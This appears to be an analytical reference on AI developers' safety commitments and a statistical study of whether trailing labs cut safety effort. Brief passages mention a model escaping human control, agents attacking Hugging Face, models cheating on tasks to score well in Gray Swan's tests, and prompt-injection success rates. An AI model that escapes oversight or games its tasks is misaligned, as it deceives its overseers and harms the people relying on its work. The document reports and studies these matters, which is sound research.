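### What Anthropic promises when it leads

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was committed until February 2026 to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this commitment with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever other companies do. The second set contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it says it can't commit to doing unilaterally.

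This made the policy firmer in one respect. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could have lowered its protections against chemical and biological weapons because of a careless rival. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections, without that exception. The stronger measures for more dangerous models, however, now depend on competitors.

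Appendix A of the policy explains how. Its two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. In the April edition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would apply the appendix in roughly this order:

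1. It asks whether it has built a highly capable model or will do so imminently. If not, neither commitment to delay applies.
2. It asks whether there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If so, Anthropic is in the lead. It must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
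3. If it is not in the lead, it asks whether there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. If so, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
4. If even one of those competitors falls short, or the evidence is unclear, Anthropic has made no commitment to delay.

Anthropic also makes a commitment that applies to models of any capability. If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that measure, but will not necessarily delay anything.

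Step 4 does not require Anthropic to go ahead. The company wrote that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If it goes ahead based largely on an argument about marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

### How big is a significant lead?

Under Anthropic's policy, the test for a significant lead is whether Anthropic believes it has one. The policy gives no number of months, benchmark or list of competitors for judging this. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decides questions of interpretation.

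Public measures would help little here, because ECI tracks released models, while the appendix is about who will "soon" develop a model that may never be released. Suppose Anthropic expects to reach the threshold in March. If it has clear evidence that no rival will reach it before the following January, it has months to work on its safety argument. If a rival might reach it in April, Anthropic probably has no commitment to delay under step 2, even though it is ahead.

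A leader that waits until either its safety work or its rival catches up roughly follows the pacing profile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The policy therefore predicts a different pattern from the testable version of the claim, which is about falling further behind. Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse when a long lead becomes a short one. Its lag is still zero at that point, so only its distance from its closest follower would show the change. Slipping from one month behind to five would then change nothing in step 2.

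Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since, but version 3.4, from July 2026, has the same table of commitments. That version narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but other factors slowed it by as much, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, so the commitments to delay would not yet apply.

### OpenAI's framework since August 2026

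After its agents attacked Hugging Face and its Astra model showed signs of Critical cyber capability, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop its Preparedness Framework further. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

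Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework to codify the company's new practices. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by then, so the existing framework's clause about rivals probably still applies.

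OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has no such clause. It sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's careless release doesn't change that baseline. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside this document.

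### Does restraint by one developer lower the total risk?

The companies argue in their defense that safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model has none. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

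The strength of the first argument depends on how many would-be attackers would move to a rival's model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 people try to misuse a careful developer's model, whose safeguards let 5% through, while a rival's equally capable model lets 50% through. If all 1,000 would move to the rival's model, 500 get through regardless of the careful developer's safeguards. If only half would move, 250 get through at the rival and 25 at the careful developer, for a total of 275. Lowering the careful developer's safeguards to the rival's level would raise that total to 500.

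Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker would move to the weakest model. Some may not know which model that is or may find it harder to use. Attackers may also get more out of two poorly protected models than out of one. The defense is weaker still for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of users exposed. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

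### Objections to judging risk by rivals

Even where the defense works in principle, a company has to know what its rivals' models can do and how well they are protected. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold. Companies know less about their rivals' models than about their own, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. Anthropic concedes in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

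InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, has described making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. If so, OpenAI will rarely be able to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker, and the clause in its framework that requires this confirmation should rarely apply.

Mistakes about rivals can also lower safeguards on average, even if companies are as likely to overrate a rival's safeguards as to underrate them. A company that underrates them may weaken its own, while one that overrates them usually leaves its own unchanged. Anthropic's promise to copy better safety measures partly offsets this, but the clause OpenAI added in 2025 only allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

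Williams and colleagues also worry that standards will erode. This could happen suddenly, if one careless developer leads others to lower their safeguards to keep up, or gradually. If ten successive decisions each raise the total risk by 5%, which each company considers small, together they raise it by 63%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this erosion but doesn't stop it, because each time that developer weakens its safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own again.

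This criticism shows that the clauses could be dangerous, but it doesn't show that they have done harm. Removing them might not help much, since a company under pressure could rewrite its framework. A clause with OpenAI's conditions at least requires the company to announce what it has done.

### A careless rival is not the same as a lead

The clauses deliberately allow rivals to affect safety decisions, but most of them are not about being behind. OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's from 2024, depends on another developer's weak safeguards, so a leader can use it too. If OpenAI were six months ahead and a laggard released a High-capability model with poor safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own even though its lead had not shrunk. Similarly, in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a rival's last unsafe choice predicted players' behavior better than their position did.

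A researcher who ignored this difference could underestimate or overestimate the effect of position. If a trailing developer cut its safeguards because it was behind and the leader then copied it, position would seem not to matter. If a trailing developer relaxed its safeguards because the leader had done so, the researcher would wrongly attribute the change to its being behind. Only Anthropic's commitment for when it leads depends directly on position, although Meta's threshold and Google's security provision are also easier for a trailing developer to take advantage of.

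### Evidence that anyone has used a clause

The GovAI brief describes what the clauses permit and reports no case of a company using one. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was preparing for a situation in which careful developers pause while others continue, but that this had not yet happened.

If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under its clause, it would have to announce the change. Anthropic's main record would be the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, it must use the report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If Anthropic decided that its lead was no longer significant, there could be little public trace, because outsiders would find it hard to tell that it had not delayed.

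The best-known recent decisions were cautious. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, which weakened its competitive position, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. It is unclear whether Appendix A contributed to the delay.

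## Comparing developers when there are so few

Comparing developers shows what they have done, rather than how managers say in their policies that they might react to rivals. The simplest comparison ranks developers by how far behind they are and by safety grade on the same day. In June 2026, the developers that were further behind had clearly worse grades. The reason is much harder to determine, because there are only nine developers and they also differ in funding, size, age and culture.

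### Nine developers on 3 June 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer index on 3 June 2026, so that is the best date for measuring each developer's lag. The table combines its safety scores with the lags on that date. The lags come from applying the strict look-up method to Epoch AI's index scores from late May. Computing power is in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The lags and all the correlations below are this reference's own calculations.

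| Developer | Lag in months | Safety score | Funding | Computing power | Founded | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 2.28 | Independent | 1.74 | 2015 | AGI that benefits everyone |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 2.01 | Cross-subsidized | 1.58 | 2010 | AGI research |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 2.66 | Independent | 1.19 | 2021 | Safety research on frontier models |
| Meta | 3.9 | 1.32 | Cross-subsidized | 1.00 | 2004 | Social networking |
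| xAI | 6.5 | 0.65 | Doubtful | 0.64 | 2023 | Understanding the universe |
| Alibaba Cloud | 7.9 | 0.87 | Cross-subsidized | No figure | 2009 | Cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | 6.5 to 9.9 | 0.47 | Doubtful | No figure | 2023 | AGI research |
| Z.ai | 9.9 | 0.88 | Independent | No figure | 2019 | Commercial AI from a university lab |
| Mistral | Over 17 | 0.33 | Independent | No figure | 2023 | Open models from Europe |

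Some of these lags are rough. DeepSeek's April model improved on its previous best but did not pass Kimi K2.6, so the table gives a range for its lag. Mistral's lag is based on its Medium 3 model from May 2025, and a newer model might shorten it. Alibaba's depends on GPT-5 Pro having kept its narrow lead over GPT-5. Alibaba's best model scored 150.16 and Z.ai's scored 149.94, while GPT-5 scored 150, so a difference of 0.22 points accounts for the two months between their lags. Epoch AI has also rescored many models since May, so a few of these lags differ from the ones calculated earlier from its September data.

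### The correlation between lag and safety

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

> ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of developers and *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks. Here we rank the developers from the shortest lag to the longest and from the best safety score to the worst. Z.ai is eighth by lag and fifth by safety, so its *d* is 3 and it adds 9 to the sum. With DeepSeek in the middle of its range, the nine squared differences add up to 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120/720 = 0.83.

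A single unusual company can produce a high correlation in such a small group, so it is worth leaving out each one in turn.

| Left out | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.83 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.81 |
| Anthropic | 0.83 |
| Meta | 0.76 |
| xAI | 0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | 0.83 |
| Z.ai | 0.90 |
| Mistral | 0.76 |
| All three Chinese developers | 0.83 |

The result does not depend on any single company. Moving DeepSeek from one end of its range to the other changes the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.86.

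Leaving the three Chinese developers out of the figure is a useful check. The Future of Life Institute thinks their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. All three also trail, so any link between lag and safety across the nine developers could be partly due to differences between countries.

The correlation rises to 0.95 if we replace the overall score with the grade for Risk Assessment, which covers the testing developers actually did. OpenAI leads that domain because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more kinds of outside testers. The four developers furthest behind in the table's ranking all got an F. The correlation may partly reflect that weaker models need less testing.

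### How much could be chance?

We can answer this with an *exact permutation test*. We keep each developer's lag fixed, reassign the safety scores among the developers in every possible order, and calculate the correlation each time. The *p-value* is the share of orders that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. A two-sided test counts strong correlations in both directions, because a finding that leaders were less careful would have been just as interesting. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

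With four developers there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. One matches the order by lag and one reverses it, so even a perfect result has a p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%. A study of four developers therefore can't reach significance at the usual 5% level by this test. With five there are 120 orders, and a perfect result has a p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%. But if two neighbors in the ranking swap places, the correlation falls to 0.9 and the p-value rises to 10/120, or 8.3%.

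| Developers | Possible orders | Smallest possible p-value | Correlation needed to pass 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8.3% | Impossible |
| 5 | 120 | 1.7% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.3% | 0.89 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.04% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.005% | 0.74 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.0006% | 0.70 |

The correlation is easily significant for all nine developers, with a p-value of about 0.8%, and for every group of eight. Without the Chinese developers, the correlation among the remaining six is almost the same, but the p-value is 5.8%. For the five American developers, the correlation is 0.70 and the p-value is 23%.

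The test also assumes that any developer could have received any score, independently of the others. That is doubtful for the three Chinese developers, which are under the same government. If we average them and count them as one, seven developers remain, and the correlation is 0.86, above the 0.79 the test requires for that number.

So the pattern among all nine is probably not a coincidence. But the p-value would be just as low if something other than lag had caused the whole pattern.

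### What changes in a week

Among the five American developers, the result depends heavily on when the lags are measured. On 3 June, Anthropic had the best safety score but only the third-shortest lag. Six days later it released Claude Fable 5, which, as ProPakistani reported, took first place on ECI from GPT-5.5 Pro. With the lags from 10 June and the same safety scores, the two rankings match perfectly, which raises the correlation from 0.70 to 1.00 and lowers the p-value from 23% to 1.7%. Counting Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld, could have the same effect.

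Rescoring old models also changes the correlation. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic was ahead of Google on 3 June and Meta was level with xAI, which makes the correlation 0.87 for the five American developers.

The link can instead look weaker if we measure position differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Arena ratings from March 2026 for six of the nine developers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and xAI, at 1,495, was a single point ahead of Google. OpenAI came fourth with 1,481, followed by the two Chinese developers, Alibaba with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. The correlation with safety is 0.60 if we rank these six by Arena rating and 0.77 if we rank them by lag. Most of the difference comes from xAI, which has one of the worst safety scores but was second on Arena.

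### Sorting by position and funding

To find out whether funding explains the pattern, we would like to compare developers with the same kind of funding but different positions in the race. Here are the nine again, with their safety scores.

| | Independent | Cross-subsidized | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than four months behind | Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) | Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32) | None |
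| Further behind | Z.ai (0.88), Mistral (0.33) | Alibaba Cloud (0.87) | xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) |

The developers near the frontier score higher however they are funded, which is evidence against funding being the whole explanation. The groups are too small to conclude much else. Near the frontier, the independent developers score about 0.8 higher on average than the cross-subsidized ones, but there are only two companies in each group. Further back, Alibaba scores slightly above the average of the two clearly independent developers.

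There are theoretical reasons to expect a developer with a rich parent company to be more careful than a startup. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists things that can distort how much care a company takes. One is being *judgment-proof*, meaning the company doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause, so it has less to lose from a disaster. Another is financial distress, when a company's need to survive distorts its choices. The top row of the table points the other way, but four companies are too few to refute the theory.

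### xAI and other doubtful cases

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX combines with xAI at a $1.25-trillion valuation* (2026). Reports differ on how that value was divided. BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO this year* (2026) gives $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI, but those figures come from earlier share sales and funding rounds and total only $1.03 trillion. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI* cites Reuters for $1 trillion and $250 billion, which add up to the combined valuation, and for an exchange of 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. At the reported price of $526.59 per SpaceX share, an xAI share was worth $75.46, the same as the cash price some xAI executives could take instead.

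The merger formally changed xAI from an independent developer to a cross-subsidized one, but SpaceX could not easily cover xAI's costs. The Los Angeles Times reported that xAI was burning around $1 billion a month, and BetaNews put SpaceX's 2025 profit at an estimated $8 billion, enough to cover about eight months of that spending. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 20 May, was a step toward selling shares to the public, which would again bring in money from outside investors. The form also gives SpaceX's main industry code as 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing, so AI is more than a sideline funded by the rocket business.

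The timing adds another problem. xAI's Risk Assessment grade is for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, when the company was still independent. For that testing decision, xAI belongs in the independent column. For a release in May 2026 it probably belongs in the other one. (Anyone merging datasets should also know that xAI became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, so the same company can appear under two names.)

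DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder. High-Flyer's trading profits supported DeepSeek, so DeepSeek fits the definition of a cross-subsidized developer. But High-Flyer is far smaller than Alphabet, and a bad year can wipe out its profits. If cross-subsidy matters because it lets a developer wait for returns, DeepSeek may have been less able to wait than Google DeepMind.

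OpenAI and Anthropic count as independent, but some of their biggest investors are large technology companies (Microsoft for OpenAI, Amazon and Google for Anthropic). Such an investor can be nearly as patient as a parent company. Because Google owns a stake in Anthropic, it would also share in the profits if Anthropic won the race, which in the formal models would lower Google's enmity toward Anthropic. If we moved OpenAI and Anthropic to the cross-subsidized column, no independent developer would be near the frontier, and we could no longer compare the two kinds of funding there.

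### Why regression can't separate the causes

The usual way to deal with several possible causes is *regression*, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. This requires developers that differ in one respect and are alike in the others. If two possible causes always vary together, regression can't separate their effects.

Size is the hardest factor to separate from lag. The five American developers fall in the same order whether ranked from most computing power to least or from shortest lag to longest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The correlation of 0.70 between lag and safety is therefore equally a correlation between size and safety. The Chinese developers probably fit the same pattern, at least by revenue. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

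Nationality is nearly as hard to separate from being behind. All four developers from outside the United States are more than four months behind, and so is one American developer, xAI. A regression of the safety scores on being far behind and being foreign can estimate the first effect only by comparing xAI (0.65) with the other four American developers (2.07 on average), and the second only by comparing the four foreign developers (0.64 on average) with xAI. By these estimates, being far behind lowers the score by 1.42 points and being foreign lowers it by 0.01. This split depends on how the graders judged xAI. If xAI had kept the D it got in the previous index, worth 1.0 on the institute's scale, the estimates would have been 1.07 and 0.36.

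Adding variables makes the small number of developers a bigger problem. A regression with lag, funding, size and founding culture has five numbers to estimate, counting the baseline. With five developers, it would normally fit the data perfectly whatever their scores, so the fit would not be evidence that any of these variables matters.

### The causal paths

It helps to write down what could affect what:

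- Lag → safety effort. This is the claim.
- Safety effort → lag. A developer that tests for longer releases later.
- Founding culture → lag, and founding culture → safety effort.
- Funding → lag, and funding → safety effort.
- Lag → funding → safety effort. Investors prefer leaders, and money pays for safety work.

A cautious founding culture can hide a real effect of lag, but the table suggests it can also make lag seem to affect safety when it doesn't. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all started by people who expected very powerful AI and worried about it early on. These three have the best safety scores and the shortest lags. Perhaps the same belief made their founders start early and take the dangers seriously. In that case, developers that came to AI later or for other reasons would be further behind and less careful, but their lag would not have caused the carelessness.

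Age could explain the pattern too. The three companies with the lowest scores, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. A young company starts behind and has had less time to write policies and hire safety staff. In a random ordering, the three youngest of nine companies would come last 1 time in 84, but searching a table for patterns can turn up one this unlikely by chance.

Culture and age are confounders, so researchers would want to control for them if they could measure them well. Funding is harder to handle because it is both a confounder and one of the ways falling behind can reduce testing. In an invented example, falling five months behind makes a developer cut its testing by 10 days: 4 because managers are in a hurry, and 6 because investors put in less money and the testing budget shrinks. A regression that holds funding constant would estimate the effect at only 4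 days, because it would leave out the 6 days caused by the loss of funding.

A poorly funded developer may be both slow and careless from the start, so leaving funding out doesn't solve the problem. The best compromise is to control for the funding a developer had before its position changed. For example, if xAI joined SpaceX partly because it could not afford to catch up alone, its new funding was a result of its position, and controlling for that funding would be a mistake.

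Even a detailed account of one decision can leave its cause unclear. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk Spacex xAI Merger* relays a Washington Post report that growing pressure on xAI led Musk to loosen the restrictions on Grok, which contributed to people using it to make sexual images without consent. The decision seems to fit the claim that trailing developers take more safety risk, since xAI was behind its rivals, but xAI was also losing $1 billion a month and run by Musk. Any one of these three factors could have been enough to cause the decision.

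### The developers that are missing

A table of current developers leaves out the ones that gave up, ran out of money or sold themselves to a larger company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, for example, noted in October 2026 that Nvidia was to buy Reflection, an American startup that develops open models. If the companies that disappear differ from the survivors in how careful they are, comparing only the survivors gives misleading results, a problem known as *survivorship bias*.

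If careful laggards go out of business more often than careless ones, falling behind can seem to make developers careless even when no developer has changed its behavior. Suppose a field has ten leaders and ten laggards, with five careful developers in each group, so position has no effect on care. Safety work is expensive, and laggards have little money to spare. Four of the five careful laggards go out of business, but only one of the careless ones does, and all the leaders survive. A researcher who arrives later finds that half the leaders are careful but only one in five of the remaining laggards is.

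The bias could also go in the opposite direction. If lawsuits and scandals drive out careless laggards while rich leaders survive theirs, the remaining laggards will make laggards in general seem more careful than they are. To find out which bias is more common, a researcher would have to follow every developer that was trying to build frontier models in, say, 2023, including those that later quit.

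The choice of companies also affects the result. Mistral is new to the index this time, and without it the correlation is 0.76. Moonshot AI isn't in the index, although in late May its Kimi K2.6 scored higher than any model from the three Chinese companies in the index. A good or bad grade for Moonshot would have changed the result too.

### Would more data help?

With more developers, a weaker correlation would be statistically significant. The threshold is about 0.59 with 12 developers and about 0.45 with 20. But almost every company one could add, such as Moonshot, Tencent or Xiaomi, trails the frontier, and the comparison is short of leaders. If scores vary equally in both groups, the uncertainty in the difference between 4 leaders and 5 laggards is proportional to √(1/4 + 1/5), or 0.67. Adding 15 laggards would reduce this by only 18%, to 0.55, and even an unlimited number would leave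 it at 0.5. The added companies would also resemble the leaders even less than the current laggards do.

Counting model releases instead of companies gives a larger sample, but releases by one developer resemble each other. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the AI safety startup Gray Swan of how often models cheat to score well on a task. Models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, took the best seven places. For comparing developers, those seven results are closer to two independent observations than to seven.

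Statisticians adjust for this with the *effective sample size*:

> effective sample size = number of releases / (1 + (releases per developer − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between releases by the same developer. With 44 releases from four developers, or 11 each, and an *r* of 0.5, the effective sample size is 44/6, or about 7. If *r* is 0.9, it is 4.4, hardly more than the number of companies. A permutation test that respects this has to move all of a developer's releases together, and with four developers that brings us back to 24 possible orders. (Releases are much more useful for following one developer as its lag changes, because then its culture stays roughly the same.)

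A single outside team can put all the developers' releases through the same tests, but developers can rank differently on different tests. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But when the testers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon resisted best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Part of that contrast may be due to differences between Google's small and large models. Still, a study that used only one of these tests could make Google look either careless or very cautious, depending on the test.

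The remaining option is to borrow evidence from industries with more firms. In *Bayesian* statistics, a researcher starts with a *prior*, an estimate based on earlier evidence, and combines it with the new data, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that studies of other industries suggest that a developer cuts one day of testing for each month it falls behind, give or take one day. The AI data suggest four days, give or take three. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives

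> (1/1² × 1 + 1/3² × 4) / (1/1² + 1/3²) = 1.3 days

The AI data have barely moved the estimate. If the researcher doubts that other industries are a good guide and widens the prior's uncertainty to three days, the estimate becomes 2.5 days. With so few developers, the estimate depends more on how relevant the researcher judges other industries to be than on the AI data, so the researcher should make that judgment before seeing the results.

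Weightlifters and structural biologists don't make decisions much like an AI company's. Trout's general catalogue of distortions, which includes competition and financial distress, draws mainly on economic theory. Airlines might be a better source, because there are hundreds of them and there are public records of their finances and accidents. But regulators set minimum safety standards for every airline, and a struggling one can't skip the inspections, so a weak effect among airlines might understate how much more risk a trailing AI developer would take.

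## Following one developer as its position changes

Comparing a developer with itself at different dates makes it easier to separate the effect of falling behind from the effects of founding culture and other lasting traits. OpenAI has the same founders in every year, so if it tests its models for less time when behind than when leading, the founders' early beliefs can't explain the difference.

### Removing what stays the same

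Researchers call data that follow several developers over time a *panel*. A standard equation for such data is

> *E*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *m*ₜ + *b* × *L*ᵢₜ + *u*ᵢₜ

- *E*ᵢₜ is the safety effort that developer *i* puts into a model it releases in month *t*, such as the number of days outside testers have the model.
- *a*ᵢ is the developer effect. It covers everything that raises or lowers this developer's effort by the same amount at every date, including its founding culture.
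- *m*ₜ is the month effect, which covers whatever changes effort equally for all developers in that month, such as better tools for automated testing.
- *L*ᵢₜ is the developer's lag in months, measured before it decided how much to test.
- *b* is the change in effort for each additional month of lag. The claim that trailing makes developers less careful predicts that *b* is negative.
- *u*ᵢₜ is the error, meaning everything else that affected this release.

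Here is the smallest possible example, with invented numbers.

| Developer | Lag in spring | Lag in autumn | Testing in spring | Testing in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 5 months | 30 days | 12 days |
| B | 3 months | 3 months | 20 days | 14 days |

A cut its testing by 18 days and B by 6. B's lag did not change, so its 6-day cut is an estimate of the industry-wide change. The other 12 days of A's cut are attributed to its four additional months of lag, so *b* is −3 days per month. A may have tested longer than B in the spring because its founders were more cautious, but this doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only changes within each developer.

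In the equation, the developer effects are 33 days for A and 29 for B, and the month effect is 0 in spring and −6 in autumn. A's autumn testing time is then 33 − 6 − 3 × 5 = 12 days. The equation has four unknowns and the table has four testing times, so it would fit perfectly whatever the times were. A researcher needs more releases to judge how reliable the −3 is.

### What the equation leaves in

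The developer effect removes only what stays the same about a developer, and cultures change over time. Google merged its Brain laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023, and Meta brought in new leaders for its AI work in 2025. The culture may change even under the same founders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. If developer A's head of safety had resigned during the summer, and the resignation alone had shortened testing by 8 days, the true effect of lag would be −1 day per month instead of −3.

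Newer models are more capable, so they can do more harm and need more testing. Month effects remove the part of this trend that all developers share. But a developer that falls behind improves more slowly than the others, so its next model may need less additional testing than theirs. This smaller increase in testing would look like carelessness in the equation's results.

Adding each model's capability to the regression is of limited help. The frontier is the same for every developer in a given month, so a developer's capability determines its distance from the frontier. If the frontier is at 160 points, a developer at 155 is 5 points behind. The regression can separate capability from distance only because it measures distance with the developer's previous model and capability with its new one. Comparing models with similar scores, such as Grok 4 and o3, is more reliable.

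The small number of developers also makes it hard to judge statistical significance. Releases by one developer resemble each other, so researchers usually calculate *clustered* standard errors, which treat each developer's releases as a group. These errors are reliable with several dozen groups but tend to be too small with only a handful, which makes chance results look significant.

The *wild cluster bootstrap* is a common remedy. The researcher first fits the equation assuming lag has no effect, which leaves an error for each release. The researcher then tosses a coin for each developer to decide whether to keep its errors or reverse the sign of all of them, rebuilds the data with these errors, and estimates *b* again. Repeating this for every combination of tosses shows how large an estimate can arise when lag has no effect.

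Five developers have 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns and seven have 2⁷ = 128. Reversing every sign gives an equally strong result in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.3%, with five developers and 2/128, or 1.6%, with seven. A study of the five American developers therefore can't reach the usual 5% level by this method, however strong the effect. Researchers can use six multipliers instead of two, which gives 7,776 patterns for five developers, but the evidence still comes from only five developers.

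### A rival's release as an outside shock

Even a perfect panel doesn't explain why a developer's lag changed. If the developer fell behind because its managers were distracted, the distraction may have affected testing as well. An *event study* addresses this by using an outside event that changed developers' positions. The researcher lines up releases by how long before or after the event they came, and checks whether the developers whose positions changed most also changed their safety effort most. This works only if the developers' safety efforts were following parallel trends before the event and nobody acted in anticipation of it.

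A rival's release is a natural choice for an event study because the rival picks the date. But a leader's release can leave a laggard's look-up lag unchanged, as the release of GPT-6 Astra did for Google, so the study has to use the division method or the gap in points instead.

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 looks like a good candidate. R1 was a downloadable model that worked through problems step by step, as OpenAI's best models did. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. DeepSeek probably did not choose its release date based on how long American companies were testing their models, so in that sense the timing was independent of those companies' safety choices. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded on 27 January that the company would "pull up some releases".

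In other respects, the timing of R1's release makes it a poor experiment. Donald Trump took office the same day and revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. A fall in American testing after that date could be due to either event. DeepSeek had also shown a preview of R1 in November, so the release was not a complete surprise. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, may have prompted both DeepSeek's work and its rivals' hurry.

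R1 also did not raise the frontier, so its release left no other developer further behind. It brought DeepSeek to within about a month of the frontier, which makes it a test of whether a leader, in this case OpenAI, cuts corners when a follower gets closer. The timing of the release was not independent of DeepSeek's own safety practices, because a developer that tests less can release sooner.

A researcher could easily misread OpenAI's releases after R1. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, but this was on the schedule Altman had given on 17 January, when he wrote that outside testers had finished with the model and that it would ship in about two weeks. There is a stronger case that OpenAI rushed Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool on 2 February and didn't publish the system card until 25 February. But only subscribers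 to OpenAI's most expensive plan had access at first, and OpenAI published the card when it offered the tool to more people.

### Nine decisions and what came before them

The table lists nine decisions from 2023 to 2026 with each developer's position at the time. Lags given in months are calculated with the look-up method and ECI.

| Date | Developer | Position | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Google | Behind OpenAI | Opened its Bard chatbot to the public despite staff objections |
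| March 2025 | Google | About level with OpenAI | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | At or near the lead | Reportedly gave testers days instead of months |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | 2.3 to 4.1 months behind in April, but probably ahead counting unreleased models | Kept its Mythos-class models from general release |
| April 2026 | Meta | 18.8 months behind | Finished outside tests of Muse Spark before its staff used it widely |
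| August 2026 | OpenAI | 2.3 months behind | Announced a two-week pause in some training |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Leading | Paused training of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By mid-September 2026 | Meta | 6.8 months behind at the end of August | Delayed a Muse model |
| By late October 2026 | Anthropic | At or near the lead | Postponed training its next generation of models |

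Google's decision to launch Bard in 2023 best fits the claim that trailing developers take more safety risk. The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard had urged Google not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled her own team's warning that it wasn't ready. No incident, new law or share sale gave Google a reason to hurry, so its trailing position is the most plausible explanation.

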